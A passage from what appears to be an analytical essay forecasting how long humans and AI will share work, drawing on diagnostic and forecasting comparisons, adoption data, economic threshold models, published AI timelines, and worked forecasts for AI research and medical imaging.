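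*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar range of behaviour among 244 consultants who used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. About 60% worked with it continuously, 14% used it only for selected parts, and 27% handed over nearly everything. The selective users were the most likely to recommend the right brand. The continuous users sometimes asked GPT-4 to check a wrong answer and were persuaded when it defended that answer.

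The consultants chose their own way of working, so those who used GPT-4 selectively may have been more able to begin with. The report of the experiment gives no score for GPT-4 alone. The closest substitute is the accuracy of the consultants who handed their work over to it. They were less accurate than the selective users, which suggests that careful people could still improve on that model.

### Doctors and AI in 2026

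In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. It can simulate a panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to revise the diagnosis (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). Both the AI and the doctors had to work through each case in steps instead of reading a complete file.

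EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results for two sets of cases, one of them a set of 304 very hard cases from a medical journal.

| Group | Very hard cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors with textbooks and online references | 36% | – |
| Doctors without references | 22% | – |
| Doctors (conditions not separately reported) | – | 47% |

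The published comparison tested the AI against individual doctors but included no group of doctors using the AI. It therefore shows a large gap between the two, but not whether a doctor working with the AI would raise or lower its 83% score. If doctors could recognise even some of the 17% of cases the AI missed, and left its other answers unchanged, a team would do better than the AI alone. The trials with GPT-4 are a reason to doubt that doctors would leave those other answers unchanged.

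The human score also depends heavily on the conditions. References added 14 points, and a team of specialists might have added more. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), doctors diagnosed 20% of the hard cases correctly and ordered $2,963 worth of tests per case. OpenAI's o3 model, used without Microsoft's system, reached 78.6% but spent $7,850, so some of its advantage may have come from ordering more tests. More testing cannot explain most of the gap in the newer study, where EconoTimes reports that a cheaper version of MAI-DxO still scored 81%.

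The gap was smaller in a test on real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study at a Boston hospital that tested OpenAI's o1 model on emergency cases at three stages, from arrival to admission. At arrival, when staff knew least, the model named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for doctors. Because o1 dates from 2024, the study probably understates what current systems can do. It also tested the AI alone, not doctors and AI working together.

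Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. If the study added a group of doctors who see the AI's assessment before deciding, it would also test whether there is still a medical reason for the mixed phase.

### Professional forecasters and bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI bots on questions about real events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' score relative to the professionals', where zero means a tie.

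| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A gap of 20 points shrank to a quarter of a point in about a year. The remaining gap is easily explained by chance (p = 0.935, so equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time). A straight line through the first four results would have shown the bots falling about 3.5 points further behind each quarter. The questions and entrants change each season, so a trend across a few results may not be real.

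The result also depends on which bots and professionals are compared. The best ten bots tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points. Four of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also points to rough equality, in this case between AI models and people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

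A tie does not mean that people have stopped being useful. Suppose the professionals give an event a probability p and the bots give it q, and the score is the squared error, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The error of their average is

((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)²

The first two terms on the right are the average of the two separate errors. The last term reduces that average by an amount that depends only on how far the forecasts differ. If the two sides are equally accurate overall and ever disagree, the average of their forecasts must therefore have a lower error than either side alone. Averaging also avoids the checker's problem, since nobody has to judge which side is right in a particular case.

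Averaging in the professionals' forecasts can still help after the bots become more accurate than the professionals. The average beats the bots alone as long as the professionals' mean squared error exceeds the bots' by less than half the mean squared disagreement between them. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the mean squared disagreement is 0.04, so averaging would help until the professionals' error was 0.02 worse. Giving the professionals less weight could extend the benefit further. But if people read the bots' forecasts before making their own, the two sets of forecasts will differ less and most of the benefit will disappear.

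On an equal budget, the professionals may already be redundant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. That money would buy many AI forecasts, and the averaging argument applies to those too, provided they come from systems that make different mistakes.

### A physicist's account

Some work has no score, so the best evidence may be testimony from people who do it. The theoretical physicist Antoine Tilloy wrote in November 2026 that since about August, publicly available AI models had been stronger than most theoretical physicists, Tilloy included, at most technical tasks. In *The short age of dragon riders*, Tilloy (2026) counts most of what doctoral students in the field used to do each day as technical. The models do long calculations, write proofs, turn well-posed problems into code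 and run simulations to check their own conjectures.

In Tilloy's experience, AI models are still worse than the best researchers at finding good questions and escaping dead ends. People therefore contribute by choosing the problem and directing the work. Tilloy calls this "riding the dragon" and expects it to be brief. Models can improve by practising on problems with checkable answers, so a shortage of human writing to learn from no longer limits them. Tilloy also thinks that planned increases in computing power will allow two more generations of improvement without new ideas.

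Tilloy has watched the change from inside the field and admits to losing skills that were a source of pride, which makes the account of the technical work fairly credible. The forecast is weaker evidence, because models get better at calculations by practicing on problems with checkable answers, while it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good one. Tilloy also gives no date for the end of the period.

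In principle, researchers could give physicists, AI systems and teams of both the same broad subject for six months, then ask referees to rank the papers without knowing who wrote them. But Tilloy says the models become noticeably stronger every three months, so the results would apply to models already two steps out of date.

### What a score leaves out

Rare cases are one reason to keep a person even after the team's score drops below the AI's. If a dangerous kind of case occurs once in 10,000, a test with 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of including one. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, the checker in the earlier example causes about 171 extra ordinary mistakes per 10,000 cases. If the checker also reliably prevents one disaster per 10,000 cases, keeping them is worthwhile when the disaster is more than 171 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, leaving aside their pay. That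 could easily be true in medicine. But the checker might also cause a disaster by overruling the AI, and an ordinary test would be just as likely to miss that.

The score doesn't measure accountability either. A hospital may need a doctor who can explain a decision to the family, testify in court or lose a licence for negligence. None of this makes the diagnosis more accurate, so a more accurate AI doesn't remove the need for it. A forecaster should treat accountability as a rule that keeps people in the work, and estimate separately how long the rule will last.

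Tests also score answers against a goal chosen in advance. A diagnostic study scores whether the disease was named correctly, but a patient may care more about avoiding a painful test than about learning exactly which untreatable condition they have. Someone has to find out what the patient wants before anyone can score the answer. Researchers disagree about goals as well. Tilloy thinks research exists to produce results, and criticises mathematicians who say that human understanding was the real aim all along. On the mathematicians' view, a correct proof that nobody understands is only a partial success, so people could remain necessary however good the proofs became.

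Finally, tests favour questions with checkable answers. Alexander's examples of unsettled forecasting problems include conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party will win, so nobody will see what the market would have done if the other had won. Much of management and policy consists of questions like this. AI may already be better than people at them, or much worse, and a tie on ordinary forecasting questions is only indirect evidence.

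## Adjusting the historical durations for AI

The twelve replacements compared earlier had a median takeover time of about 25 years. Before applying that figure to AI, a forecaster has to ask which causes of delay in those cases also apply to AI and whether AI adds new ones. Some people expect humans and AI to share most kinds of work for only a few years, others expect decades, and a few doubt that AI will ever replace people completely.

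### The case for a few years

The number of farm horses could fall only as fast as the horses died. A company that wants a thousand more copies of an AI model can start them in an afternoon if it can get the chips. For work that is already digital, the remaining old stock is mostly people's jobs and contracts. Suppose firms buy customer support from outside suppliers on three-year contracts with evenly spread renewal dates, and every firm switches to AI at renewal. The formula for equipment with a fixed life (0.8 times the life) then gives a takeover time of 2.4 years, compared with 12 years for machines that last 15.

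Improvements to AI also reach users faster than improvements to tractors did. A farmer whose 1918 tractor could not weed maize had to buy another one, but when a developer improves a model, its customers can usually have the new version the same day. Jason Crawford, who wrote the Roots of Progress article on slow transitions, lists what steam engines needed before they could do most jobs, including rotary motion, lower fuel use and less weight. Developing these took more than a century. In 2024 Crawford made a similar list for AI, which then had little memory or ability to plan and was only starting to use tools such as web browsers. Two years later AI agents use such tools routinely, so at least some of these gaps are closing much faster than the steam engine's did.

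AI can also do part of the adaptation. AT&T had to rewire its exchanges and redesign its telephone numbers before customers could dial. For many uses of AI, the equivalent work is connecting databases, rewriting procedures and testing the results. AI can do much of this itself, but it can't change a law or a union agreement.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the mixed phase in programming to be short. In a *New York Times* interview with Ross Douthat in February 2026, he said that programming was already in a phase like the "centaur" period in chess, and that this phase might be very brief. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) gives the main reason, which is that AI is speeding up the development of better AI and might be only one or two years from building its next generation without people. Amodei has a commercial interest in this forecast,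 but he also sees unreleased models and how Anthropic's programmers use them.

A deliberate slowdown would lengthen the phase. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spent it on alignment (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). With a slowdown of that length, a forecast that assumes none would put the end of the phase about a year or two too early.

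### The case for decades

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in their sense. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their prediction that transformative economic and social effects would be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

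They have since conceded more about AI's abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, while clinical trials still take years. They think such bottlenecks should be studied and reformed, so a forecaster who accepts their argument shouldn't treat the delays as fixed.

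They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This was their first such test, and they plan to repeat it with newer models, so the result is better evidence about mid-2026 than about how long the gap will last.

Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Amodei expects recursive self-improvement soon. But Narayanan also thinks no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the rest of the economy would still have to adapt.

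Liability is one reason institutions might adapt slowly to AI. Until courts and insurers settle who pays for the damage when an AI system gives bad legal advice, a firm may keep a lawyer to sign each letter. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice, and resistance to driverless cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Better models alone do not remove obstacles like these.

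Physical equipment can also slow the transition. An AI system might work out the ideal layout for a warehouse in a minute, but the owner may not replace the conveyor belts until they wear out in ten years. The historical durations need little adjustment for work of this kind, but they are probably much too long for work that is entirely digital, easy to check and free of legal restrictions.

Crawford's guess of decades takes into account that each earlier transition was faster than the last. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took centuries. The guess is for the whole economy, so some kinds of work could finish their mixed phase much sooner.

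### Adoption on one clock

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares how quickly technologies spread after the first usable product. It starts counting in 1977 for personal computers, 1995 for the commercial internet and 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, for generative AI. The table shows the share of employed American adults who used each technology at work.

| Technology | After about 5 years | After about 7 years | Later |
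|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | – | 25% | 46% after 16 years |
| Internet | 26% | 42% | – |
| Generative AI | 33% | 45% | – |

By this measure, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the personal computer. The starting point matters, though, because few people outside research used GPT-2. Esposito and Zhang also date the products that became mass standards, the IBM PC (1981) and ChatGPT (November 2022). From those dates, AI took about three and a half years to reach 45% of workers, while computers took 12 years to reach 46%.

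These surveys count anyone who uses AI at all for their job, so they provide little evidence about replacement. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individual workers. In October 2026, 24% of American employers used AI in some part of the business.

Payroll figures show even less change. Esposito and Zhang compared industries by how much of their work language models could affect. Between late 2022 and early 2026, existing workplaces lost slightly more jobs in the more exposed industries, but the difference of 1.1 percentage points (standard error 1.9) could easily be due to chance. In their economic model, a sudden 50% improvement in AI's efficiency would immediately cut the hours that firms pay for by 4.6%, which the payroll data rule out. The same improvement spread over seven years would cut hours by only about 0.2% at the lowest point. They point out that payroll data cannot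 yet distinguish this slow change from no effect.

Hiring may show the change earlier, as horse breeding did on farms. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other work. On a similar measure by the data firm Revelio Labs, the gap in August 2026 was 20% for the youngest workers but only 7% for workers of all ages. Danish records showed no effect on pay or hours larger than 2% two years after workers adopted AI. The American figures fit the early years of a replacement, when hiring falls before total employment does, but the evidence is mixed and other causes could have reduced hiring in the same occupations.

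### How far productivity has to rise

Forecasters can also calculate the length of the mixed phase from how much AI has to improve between the start and end of the phase. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) provides a model for doing this, with three groups of workers. AI can do the tasks of "substitutable" workers, such as translators and routine coders. Companies need "complementary" workers, such as AI researchers, to build AI, and AI cannot replace them. The third group, which includes nurses and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

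As AI becomes more productive, it passes two thresholds. At the first, it becomes cheap enough to compete with substitutable workers and firms start to use it. At the second, no substitutable workers remain in ordinary production, because they have all moved into building AI, for example by checking and training models. The threshold ratio is the productivity at the second point divided by the productivity at the first. Rearranging Jackson and Kanik's equations gives

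R = [(k + s·c) / (k·(1 − c))]^c

where c is the share of the cost of building AI that pays complementary workers. In the rest of the economy, s is the share of income earned by the work that AI can do, and k is the share earned by complementary workers. The number of workers of each kind cancels out. Having more translators changes when the phase starts and ends, but not how far productivity has to rise in between.

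If productivity grows at a constant rate g, it multiplies by e^(gt) in t years. The phase ends when e^(gt) equals R, so

duration = ln(R) / g

Productivity that doubles every seven months has a g of 1.19 a year, and productivity that grows 10% a year has a g of 0.095. The table applies both growth rates to different values of c, assuming s equals k.

| Share of AI-building costs paid to complementary workers | Threshold ratio | Duration, doubling every 7 months | Duration, growing 10% a year |
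|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | None | None |
| 50% | 1.7 | 6 months | 6 years |
| 90% | 14 | 2 years | 28 years |
| 99% | 189 | 4 years | 55 years |
| 99.8% | About 1,000 | 6 years | 72 years |
| 100% | Infinite | No end | No end |

The 50% row is Jackson and Kanik's own example. A ratio of 1,000 is only an illustration, and the table shows that it requires an extreme assumption about who builds AI. The speed of improvement matters at least as much as the ratio. With a ratio of 1,000, the two growth rates give durations of about 6 and 72 years, close to the rival camps' forecasts.

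The ratio becomes infinite when substitutable workers play no part in building AI. They have no new sector to move into, so in the model they stay in their old work forever, at whatever wage lets them compete with the machine, which may be low.

The takeover time can be finite even when the ratio is infinite. In Jackson and Kanik's example of this case, AI's share of the substitutable work is (A − 1)/(A + 1), where A is AI's productivity and adoption starts at A = 1. The share reaches 10% when A is 1.22 and 90% when A is 19, a rise in A of about 16-fold. That rise takes a little over two years if productivity doubles every seven months, or about 29 years if it grows by 10% a year. By the time the share reaches 90%, the remaining workers' wages have fallen by 83%. The mixed phase ends at that point if a forecaster uses a 90% cut-off, but it never ends if the last worker has to leave first.

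The seven-month figure should be treated with caution because it comes from a benchmark. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. METR measured length by how long a task would take a person. The trend has since sped up, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months.

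But an AI that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as productive. The productivity that matters for the duration is acceptable work per dollar, including the cost of checking, and it can grow far more slowly than a benchmark score. Suppose a piece of work costs $2 in computing and $10 for a person to check. If a better model halves the computing cost, the total falls from $12 to $11, and the firm gets only about 9% more work per dollar.

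In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a similar weakness in their own forecasts. They do not know what task length would let a company dismiss its programmers, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate the gain. If AI makes engineers 50% faster today and that gain doubles every year, they will work twice as fast as they would without AI after one year, and three times as fast after two. This measure is closer to productivity, but they still have to extrapolate it far beyond anything yet measured.

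### Whether people ever drop out

In a debate in Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee forecast when AI could sustain itself without people, including by running the mines and chip factories it depends on. Cotra thought this would more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

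Lee argues that firms will automate 99% of a physical job and hire a person for the last 1%. A machine bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid robot, and it can do almost everything if somebody puts the box of parts beside it. The people hired have to be spread around the world, because a mine in Chile needs somebody on site. Lee also notes that sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well six years earlier and are still not everywhere.

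Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that AI developers are improving the brains fastest. Lee replies that robot hands are still much worse than human ones, and that a robot that needs repair after a few days' work is too expensive to replace a person. They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if every chip-factory worker vanished, other people might need decades to restart the machines, even with the textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on those workers' skills because it would be profitable, and expects future systems to work out the rest by trial and error.

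Part of the disagreement is about how many robots are needed. Cotra suggested extrapolating any clear trend in production, and mentioned current output of thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If factories make 10,000 in the first year and double their output every year, the total made passes 10 million after 10 years, 100 million after about 13 and a billion after about 17. Cotra talked about millions of robots and Lee about 100 million to a billion, so annual doubling roughly fits both the 10-year forecast and Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to mass use. If output quadrupled each year instead, the total would reach Lee's range in seven to nine years.

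These totals assume that the robots last. If each one had to be replaced after a week, factories would need to make 5.2 billion a year to keep 100 million at work, which would add six or seven years of doubling. Lee's point about reliability is therefore serious, but under steady exponential growth, poor reliability would delay the result by years rather than prevent it.

Under the 90% measure, the mixed phase would also end if people still did 1% of every job. If people did 1% of the work in each unit of output, output would have to grow 100-fold to keep the same number of them busy. Lee could be right that AI will need people for fifty years, even if most physical work finishes its mixed phase much sooner.

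Narayanan offers a different reason why people might stay involved. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan accepts that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. Jobs will then consist of the work between those tasks, such as deciding what to do next or handling something nobody has done before. Narayanan thinks people are unlikely to hand this work over because of the risk of unforeseen problems.

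New work can keep the human share above 10% if it appears quickly enough relative to the rate at which AI takes over human work. Suppose new kinds of work add a fraction n to the total each year, people do all of it at first, and AI takes over a fraction a of the remaining human work each year. The human share settles at n/(n + a).

Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. That corresponds to an n of about 1.2% a year. At that rate, people permanently keep more than 10% of the work only if AI takes over less than about 11% of what they do each year. If AI takes over 30% a year, the human share falls to about 4%.

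The weakest assumption here is that people do all the new work at first. That assumption nearly always held for past machines, which could do only the job they were designed for. A general AI system could do some new kinds of work as soon as they appear, and the human share would then settle at a lower level.

### What published forecasts imply

Forecasting how long the mixed phase will last requires a start date and an end date, and most forecasts of AI give only one. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy is an exception. Astral Codex Ten (2023) summarised its central estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's milestones concern cognitive tasks rather than all jobs, so the estimate does not cover physical work such as finding a leak in an attic, which one reader raised as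 an objection.

Davidson's method resembles the threshold calculation. It estimates how much more computing power the second milestone needs than the first, after adjusting for better algorithms, and how quickly developers will supply it. The supply grows faster as AI takes over AI research, which is why the estimated time between the milestones is so short.

Surveys of AI researchers seem to imply a far longer phase. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, 69 years later.

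Using the 69-year gap as the length of the mixed phase would be a mistake. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation soon afterwards. The survey put the two questions to different groups and told both to consider feasibility, not adoption. The gap probably reflects how the questions were worded. It is also unstable, since the same questions a year earlier gave 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

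The latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They changed their forecasts because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly due to AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this milestone arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

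This milestone is close to Cotra's parity, which normally falls in the middle of the mixed phase. A company could therefore pass it in 2027 and keep employing human researchers for years.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several other forecasters also moved their dates earlier after METR's estimate, and that many sceptics remain. In April 2025, Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, expected slower progress, with AI able to do all remote work by about 2045. His forecast is older than the others and predates the acceleration that METR measured.

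| Forecast | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, to 100% | About 3 years |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | "Every task" to "every occupation" | 69 years, mostly an effect of wording |
| Kokotajlo's group, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Probably in 2027 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI able to do all remote work | About 2045 |
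| Cotra | AI able to sustain itself without people | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | AI able to sustain itself without people | Median of 50 years |

None of these forecasts gives a date when AI will actually do 90% of any particular kind of work. Davidson's comes closest, but a forecaster who uses it has to add the time firms take to start using AI for work it can already do.

### Evidence that would separate the camps

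Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers, so better benchmark scores will not settle the argument. The camps disagree about what will happen outside the tests.

| What to measure | Result that favours a few years | Result that favours decades or no end |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between AI outperforming teams and firms removing the person | Months, and shrinking | Years, even where the work is digital |
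| Cost of acceptable work, including checking | Falls several-fold a year | Falls by 10% or 20% a year |
| AI's results on open-ended research | Expert reviewers accept its papers | They keep rejecting them as benchmark scores rise |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Their numbers start to fall as well | Only recruitment falls, then recovers |
| Who does new kinds of work | AI, from the beginning | People, for several years |

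For physical work, Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular. If robotics advances quickly but factories still make few humanoids, firms are probably pairing specialised machines with people, as Lee expects. A rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids would be a sign that Lee was wrong, even if their hands were clumsy, since owners could fit bigger knobs to their other machines. Cotra would care less about the robots' shape, but would expect automation of some kind to spread through chip-making, mining and power generation within a few years.

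Cotra also wants researchers to track how many people the AI population still depends on, which Cotra guesses is now tens of millions.

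## Three worked forecasts: software, medical imaging and road vehicles

AI research, medical imaging and road traffic are at very different stages of the shift from people to AI, so applying the same forecasting steps to all three shows which steps matter most. In each case, the mixed phase starts when AI does 10% of the work with no human help and ends when it does 90%. Some inputs are assumptions, labelled as such, and a reader who disagrees with them can replace them and recalculate the forecasts.

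### Software and AI research

The unit of work is an hour of research or engineering at a leading AI company, measured by how long a person would need to do it. AI's share is the portion of this work that AI agents finish without help after someone assigns it.

The best figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. They show how often agents completed tasks with no human intervention.

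| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may also have changed what they delegate, so the rise isn't a pure measure of ability. If researchers delegate half of their work and agents finish 40% of that half, AI does 20% of all the work and the mixed phase has already begun.

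The natural reference class is cases where machines took over a paid worker's task, in which mixed operation lasted a median of about 29 years. Most of what slowed those transitions is missing at an AI company, so the pace of the transition there depends mostly on how quickly agents improve at the work that people still do better.

The curve-fitting method used for tractors gives a first estimate. For the two-to-four-hour tasks, the ratio of unaided completions to the rest rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months. Its logarithm rose by 1.05, or about 1.8 a year, which implies a takeover time of 2.4 years and a 90% success rate in early 2028. The four-to-eight-hour tasks also reach 90% in early 2028, because their rate rose faster. But the two curves cross around the end of 2027, after which agents would do better on the longer tasks. That makes little sense, and it shows how unreliable a curve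 fitted to two data points can be.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on whether the pace will last. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an index of benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

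Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's assessment is also not a reason to double the slope of OpenAI's figures, which are from 2026, after the acceleration began, and probably already include whatever speed-up OpenAI has had. The assessment is more useful for forecasting what comes next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

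The unevenness in OpenAI's figures has the opposite effect. If half of the work is like monitoring training runs and half is like writing serving code, the average success rate is 52%, but how soon it reaches 90% depends on how quickly the harder half improves.

| Assumption | Time until the average reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| All the work is alike and starts at 52% | 14 months |
| Two kinds of work, both improving at the recent rate | 17 months |
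| Two kinds of work, the harder one improving half as fast | 33 months |

A lower starting point adds only three months. Slower improvement adds another sixteen, because once agents have nearly mastered the easy half, the average can't reach 90% until they succeed at 80% of the hard half. The tail lengthens even more, because almost all the tasks left to automate by then are hard.

AI will probably improve more slowly at the harder work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that an agent can write tests for its own program and keep correcting the program until it passes, so bad decisions along the way do little harm. In Redwood's trials, agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on large software projects with clear tests, but made between a few days' and just over a week's progress on a research task that depended on good ideas. Redwood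 also thinks that agents' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities.

Later evidence from METR is consistent with this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

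*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case for a long tail. Naam compared the length of task that benchmarks suggest agents should complete 80% of the time with the length they managed inside OpenAI. For the best models in September, benchmarks implied about 27 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out at 12 minutes. Comparing the same models on both sides cuts the gap to 33 times. Redwood had earlier put the gap between in-house tasks and METR's at only two or three times, apparently for tasks that agents complete half the time, so much of the disagreement may be about reliability. Critics also told Naam that some in-house tasks may be impossible. That matters for the endpoint too, because if people would fail at a tenth of the tasks, no worker could score above 90%.

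The forecast therefore uses several speeds, with assumed weights. For the share to rise from 20% in October 2026 to 90%, the logarithm of the ratio has to rise by 3.6, which takes two years at 1.8 a year.

| Speed compared with March to October 2026 | Years until AI's share is 90% | Date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1 | Late 2027 | 10% |
| Same | 2 | Late 2028 | 20% |
| Half | 4 | Late 2030 | 35% |
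| Quarter | 8 | Late 2034 | 20% |
| Slower, or it never gets there | – | After 2034 | 15% |

Adding up the weights gives a 30% chance that the mixed phase ends by late 2028 and a 65% chance by late 2030, so the median is around the end of 2029. There is a 75% chance that it ends after late 2027 and by late 2034. The same curve passed 10% in about May 2026, so the median length is a little under four years. If researchers delegated less and the true starting share were 10%, the two-year row would become 2.4 years. The guess about delegation therefore matters less than the speed. Similarly, in the economic model described earlier, growth mattered at least as much as the threshold ratio.

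Redwood put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Full automation is harder to reach than a 90% share, so the forecast here is slightly more cautious than Redwood's.

Ordinary software firms will take longer. Many have old programs with few tests, and customers who must approve changes. If we also assume that a typical firm follows the leading companies by three to eight years, the median for commercial software falls between 2033 and 2038. Programmers could also keep working after AI takes over their present tasks. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher expected AI to do large parts of the job by 2029, but thought people would then move to whatever AI still did badly, and keep doing so for a few more years.

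### Medical imaging

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that by 2025 American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 radiology training places. *The New York Times* found that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that his forecast had been about analysing images, and that it was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

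Part of the mistake was treating one task as the whole occupation. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Suppose AI took over all of that work tomorrow and the number of scans grew by 3% a year. The need for radiologists would fall by 36%, then return to its old level in about 15 years.

The forecast therefore covers the task. The unit is an imaging examination in the United States, and AI's share is the proportion of examinations reported without a doctor looking at the images. That share is close to zero, so the mixed phase hasn't started. If the unit were a reading instead, the clinics in the Swedish screening trial would already have been well into the mixed phase, because AI had cut radiologists' readings by 44%.

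Two other large screening studies help show what people still add. Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women for further tests at about the same rate. The researchers adjusted for known differences, but because they did not assign the AI at random, the radiologists' choices about when to use it could still account for some of the gain.

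Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) also tested AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm, and the researchers compared combinations of readers.

| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |

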